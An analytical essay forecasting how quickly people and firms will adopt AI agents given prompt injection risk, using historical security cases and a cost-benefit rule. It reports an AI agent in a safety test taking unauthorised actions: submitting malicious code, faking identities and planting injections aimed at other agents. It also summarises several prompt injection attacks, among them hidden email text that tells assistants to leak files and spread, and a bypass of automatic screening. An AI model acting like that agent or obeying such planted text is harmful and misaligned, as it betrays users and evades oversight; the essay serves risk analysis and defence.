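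How long a restriction took depended less on the damage than on how many customers needed the feature. Microsoft offered a block on dangerous attachments about a year after the Melissa virus, but took 27 years to permanently block macros in files from the internet.

The delay before attackers exploited a technology's flaws also varied widely. Macro viruses were spreading before most users knew that a document could carry one. Industrial controllers went more than a decade without a mass attack, probably because criminals could not make money from attacking them. This suggests that regular crime involving agents will begin wherever a hijacked agent can most easily send money to a stranger.

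Six cases are weak evidence. Even if they were a random sample, five out of six would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 36 to over 99 per cent. They are not a random sample, because each illustrates a different outcome and all are famous. They are also not independent. Melissa was a macro virus that spread by email attachment, and Microsoft made many of the decisions about attachments, macros and ActiveX.

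### Four views of what happens next

In Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* (2025), the software developer Steve Newman compares agents to Windows 95, which became hugely popular despite being insecure by design. Windows 95 had to run software written for MS-DOS, so it let any program change any file. Microsoft could not remove that freedom without breaking thousands of programs that relied on it, so it and the antivirus companies blocked one trick at a time. For example, when antivirus programs began checking whether files had grown longer, the Chernobyl virus hid its code in unused space inside them. Microsoft solved the underlying problem only by moving customers to a different system, Windows NT and its descendants, which took until the 2000s.

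Newman also expects a quiet period before security flaws in agents cause serious problems. Personal computers went on sale in the late 1970s, but viruses did not become a serious problem for another 10 to 15 years. He thinks the quiet period will be shorter for agents.

He acknowledges the main weakness in the comparison, which is that computer scientists in 1995 already knew how to design a secure operating system, whereas nobody knows how to secure AI, even in principle. The availability of alternatives matters more for the pace of adoption. Someone who wanted what a computer offered in 1995 had few alternatives to Windows, while someone who distrusts an agent can book the hotel herself in ten minutes. Windows 95 shows that an insecure product can succeed, but it is a poor guide to how quickly people will hand over errands they can easily do themselves.

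Andrew Odlyzko's 2019 essay *Cybersecurity is not very important* argues that the world has done well despite insecure computers and has avoided the giant digital disasters that people kept predicting. Schneier on Security's *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (2019) reproduces the abstract, which credits a "chewing gum and baling wire" approach, mostly methods borrowed from protecting the physical world. In an extract in barnoldlaw's *StickyTape and Cybersecurity* (2019), Odlyzko admits that he was among those who complained for years about managers who would not spend more on security, though he now thinks the managers were right.

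He told Communications of the ACM that most damaging attacks could have been prevented by measures every textbook recommends, so companies must have decided the measures were not worth the trouble. He does expect a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" some day, and wants governments to prepare to recover from it as they would from an earthquake. He also thinks messy software helps defenders, because attackers get lost in it and leave traces. The makers of Stuxnet, for instance, let it escape from the Iranian plant.

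Bruce Schneier, whose blog reproduced the abstract, accepted that this was true so far but worried that automation and autonomy would change it. Agents make that worry more concrete because many of the makeshift defences were people, such as a bank clerk who queried a payment or an employee who found an email odd, and an agent that acts alone removes them. Messy systems also stop hindering attackers, because an attacker who hijacks an agent controls something already set up to navigate the victim's accounts.

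Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow adoption wherever mistakes have serious consequences. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) draws on their review of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely for safety reasons. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which had done well in its maker's tests, missed two thirds of cases in use. They also say the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably has been a major barrier to useful agents. They write that booking travel is far less dangerous than driving a car, but mistakes are still serious enough that agents cannot simply learn by trial and error on real customers.

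Availability also differs from use. In an August 2024 survey, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Similarly, agents make up a tiny share of website visitors because millions of people can have an agent but seldom use it to visit websites.

Meta's Muse fits this view poorly. Millions of people were using it daily within weeks of its launch, although it can pay for things and had a publicised security flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor's slow cases mostly involve a hospital, court or regulator that can block adoption, and no such body approves ordinary consumer purchases. Their forecast therefore seems more reliable for banks and hospitals than for shoppers. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical work but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate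 how much AI will change people's lives. That disagreement is mostly about AI's eventual impact and matters less for the next three years.

The British NCSC says a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, though this is more advice to designers than a forecast. David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An agent that had just read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent a shopping agent from reading product reviews and then paying, which is most of its purpose.

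Following the NCSC's advice also carries risk, because tired employees can be confused too. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent, and the researchers replaced a routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. Anthropic's automatic screening, called auto mode, would have blocked 89 per cent of those commands, according to Willison, whose blog has followed prompt injection since 2022. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the study is the most direct evidence yet on whether people read approval requests. A firm that rejects agents and relies on human approval may not be choosing the safer option.

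### Published forecasts

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that AI agents would make 15 per cent of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024, and that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of costs, unclear value and weak risk controls. In late 2024 it had forecast that by 2028 a quarter of corporate breaches would be traced to abuse of AI agents. Forrester, another research firm, predicted in October 2025 that an agent would cause a publicly disclosed breach in 2026 and that employees would be dismissed over it.

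These numbers are hard to check. Nobody counts "work decisions", and investigators can often attribute the same breach equally well to an agent, a stolen password or a careless employee. Both firms also sell advice to companies that are deciding whether to buy agents. Their forecasts are still worth noting because they combine rapid growth, many cancellations and a steady rise in breaches, much as happened with email and Office.

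Willison predicted a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026, named after the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after NASA had launched several times with a known fault and come to regard it as acceptable. The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks AI companies are gradually doing the same, because each month without a serious attack makes precautions look unnecessary. Willison had logged no such disaster by mid-September, but he had logged a small attack in which someone anonymously published a tampered version of the coding tool Cline. The researcher Adnan Khan had already shown how to do this by planting instructions in the title of a bug report, which an AI system read automatically. The attacker used it only to install OpenClaw on people's computers, but could have installed something much worse.

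In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026) expects a worm that spreads through AI assistants. He writes that an attacker could send an email whose hidden text tells the reader's assistant to upload private files and forward the message to everyone in the address book. He thinks the conditions will be in place by late 2026 or early 2027, when many people will have AI reading their mail and freely downloadable models will be strong enough to help write the attack.

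A prompt injection worm is technically plausible. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy demonstrated one in Microsoft Word, where hidden text in one document made the Copilot assistant copy the same text into the next. According to Willison, Microsoft had 144 days' notice and still had no fix for the whole class of attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes an earlier email worm that grew slowly because it spread only when the victim later asked the assistant to draft new emails. Melissa needed a person to open a document, but then mailed itself at once. A prompt injection worm would spread as fast only if assistants could send mail without the user's approval.

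### How agents differ from the earlier cases

Vendors can change an agent far faster than Microsoft could change Office. Most agents depend on a model that runs on the maker's computers, so a new version reaches everyone at once. Willison describes how Ayush Paul tricked Claude's chat assistant into leaking a user's name, city and employer by having it follow a trail of links that spelled them out one letter at a time. Anthropic fixed the flaw by no longer letting the tool follow links in pages it had fetched. Changes like this should speed up adoption a little, because a company that can tighten its product within days has less reason to withdraw it.

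But an update that stops one attack usually doesn't stop the next. In June 2026 the security firm LayerX got AI browsers to reveal sensitive data by telling them they were playing a game. All six tools it tested leaked data, and most vendors had not fixed the problem when Horne reported it in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026). Vendors can also use quick updates to loosen limits, as OpenAI did when it extended its cloud browser from public pages to signed-in accounts within weeks.

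Agents have no way to separate instructions from data, which is a reason to expect the opposite. Companies that disliked WEP could wait two years for WPA, and websites could replace Flash with HTML5, but nothing comparable is on the way for agents. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models judge who is speaking partly by the style of the text. When they rewrote planted text so that it no longer sounded like the model's own reasoning, the average attack success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. Models evidently learn to rely on cues that attackers can imitate. In July 2026 four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to one shared flaw.

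*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) adds that models tend to decide immediately where a person would hesitate. A drive-through worker who gets a strange request can say he has to ask his boss. This weakness should slow adoption by careful organisations, which have no date for a fix to plan around, and steer them towards restricted products. It will have much less effect on people who were never waiting for a fix.

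Attackers have AI too, which probably shortens the attacker lag. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access during a hacking test, and in 19 of 122 attempts an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account and submitted malicious code to a real project. It then used a second account to vouch for the first, emailed the project's maintainers under invented names, and planted a prompt injection aimed at other coding agents. The attack failed, and the institute had deliberately switched off the safety filters. A criminal with an unrestricted model could do the same on purpose, at little cost, against thousands of targets. The companies use AI to attack their own products first, so it is hard to say who gains more overall, but the first mass attack will probably come sooner.

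Under the decision rule, L is now the combined loss from every account that the agent can open, so each extra login adds to the risk. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) notes that companies built single sign-on and their protection against data leaks on the same-origin policy. An agent that gets round the policy therefore weakens both. In January 2026 researchers showed that a single malicious email could make the assistant in Superhuman, an email program, send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly. The larger possible loss slows adoption most in companies, and it favours agents with separate, nearly empty browsers.

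Nobody has settled who pays when an agent is hijacked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls agent security a responsibility shared by developers, deployers, toolmakers, outside services and users. Anderson's cash machine example suggests that when responsibility is spread so widely, each party does less than it could. American rules on refunds for unauthorised bank transfers exclude payments by someone the customer gave access to, and it is unclear whether a hijacked agent counts. For now, this uncertainty probably speeds up consumer adoption, because people assume their bank will refund them, but one widely reported refusal could reverse the effect. Companies cannot assume a refund, so the uncertainty slows their adoption.

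### More capable agents

Agents are also becoming more useful, which raises the benefit b. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress on abilities that matter for AI research, based on tests by the evaluation group METR. In METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete, measured by how long it took people, doubled every four months, or grew about eightfold a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update adds tasks that would take people far longer and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

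The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America also reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. For many errands on the web, a computer can check only part of the result. It can check whether a flight leaves on Tuesday, but not whether the traveller would have preferred an earlier one.

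More capable agents will not raise the benefit, b, much for small errands, since delegating a ten-minute task saves at most ten minutes. The benefit grows when people can delegate work they would never have started, such as comparing forty insurance policies. Long jobs also expose the agent to more text written by strangers and are tedious to supervise. People are therefore tempted to give a stronger agent more access and pay less attention to it. The agent then meets more attacks, which partly offsets its better resistance to each one.

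### The decision rule applied to three uses

People can let an agent do research without signing in, let it work in their accounts while they approve important steps, or let it work and pay unattended. The table applies the decision rule to all three. All the dollar amounts are invented, and the two signed-in rows reuse the figures for the home user and the firm from the earlier example. The last column shows how many attacks a year the adopter could face before reaching the limit, if 0.1 per cent of attacks succeed.

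| Use | Adopter | Benefit b | Loss L | Share s | Highest tolerable p | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-out research | Home | $200 | $100 | 1 | Any | No limit |
| | Firm, per seat | $500 | $2,000 | 1 | 25% | about 290 |
| Signed in, with approval | Home | $300 | $2,000 | 0.25 | 60% | about 900 |
| | Firm, per seat | $300 | $50,000 | 1 | 0.6% | 6 |
| Unattended, with payment | Home | $600 | $10,000 | 0.5 | 12% | about 130 |
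| | Firm, per seat | $1,000 | $200,000 | 1 | 0.5% | 5 |

Unattended use has a higher benefit because nobody has to approve anything, but a much higher loss because the agent can keep spending before anyone looks. The home user's share of the loss rises to half, assuming banks will sometimes refuse refunds. A limit of 130 attacks a year is about one every three days, and an agent that reads hundreds of pages a week could meet that many.

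User approval adds less protection than it seems to. If home users refused harmful requests as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, their limit would rise only from about 900 attacks to about 1,060. Screening that caught 89 per cent of successful attacks would raise the home user's limit for unattended use from 130 attacks to about 1,160, and the firm's from 5 to about 45. Real attackers would adapt to the screening, so the gain would be smaller, but the comparison helps explain why vendors are replacing approval with screening.

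The forecasts below run to about the end of 2029. They are judgements informed by the six cases and the decision rule, and the probabilities are rough.

**Signed-out research**, in which an agent reads the web without access to the user's accounts, will probably become ordinary. There is perhaps a 90 per cent chance that by 2029 most regular users of AI assistants will have them read live web pages in a typical week, often without thinking of it as using an agent. A successful attack here mostly corrupts an answer, for example by steering the user to a bad product. The main obstacle is websites that refuse agents, so a court ruling or a general move to block them would lower the forecast more than any attack. Good evidence that planted text was changing what large numbers of people buy would also lower it. A mass attack on signed-in agents might even increase signed-out research, because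 people would switch to it.

**Signed-in tasks** should spread widely among consumers and more slowly in companies. There is about a 70 per cent chance that by 2029 at least a quarter of the regular users of the large AI assistants will let an agent into one of their accounts in a typical month. Companies will mostly allow it on short lists of approved sites. Agents will probably ask for approval less and less often, until they ask for little besides payments and messages. Coding agents made this change quickly. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for most plans in August. Two weeks later Rehberger published an attack that he said got past it 80 per cent of the time, and in a few runs auto mode also stopped Claude from shutting down the malicious program.

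Consumers say they worry more about privacy and mistakes than about security. When Android Authority asked its readers for their biggest concern about AI acting in their apps, 42 per cent of 890 votes went to privacy, 36 per cent to mistakes and 15 per cent to security. A poll of one website's readers is weak evidence, and some of them may have counted an attack as a loss of privacy.

The most informative event would be a first mass attack, such as a worm that reached 100,000 inboxes. If agents follow the pattern of email, vendors would switch off features for some days and then tighten the defaults, and use would grow again within months. If signed-in use were still well below its old level a year later, email would have been a poor comparison and the 70 per cent should fall to perhaps 30. For companies, the event to watch for is an insurer excluding hijacked agents from its cover. Firms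 that lost this cover would have to bear the largest losses themselves, and many would switch agents off.

**Unattended tasks with payment** will probably stay limited to small sums. Repeat orders from a familiar shop, under a spending cap, could well be common by 2029, because the possible loss is small and a card company can reverse the payment. There is perhaps a 25 per cent chance that by then a major consumer assistant will, by default and without asking first, pay more than $100 to a shop the user has not chosen. Companies will be slower still to allow unattended payments, except for purchases from approved suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits this use better than Newman's, since every mistake costs money and someone is held responsible for it.

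Criminals may already be targeting AI agents. In July 2026 Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Such payments attract thieves because no bank can reverse them. A wave of these thefts would lower the 25 per cent forecast, and so would a court decision that customers must pay for whatever their agents buy. The forecast should roughly double if a large card network promised to refund losses from hijacked agents, since the network would then risk its own money when deciding which agents were safe enough to make payments.
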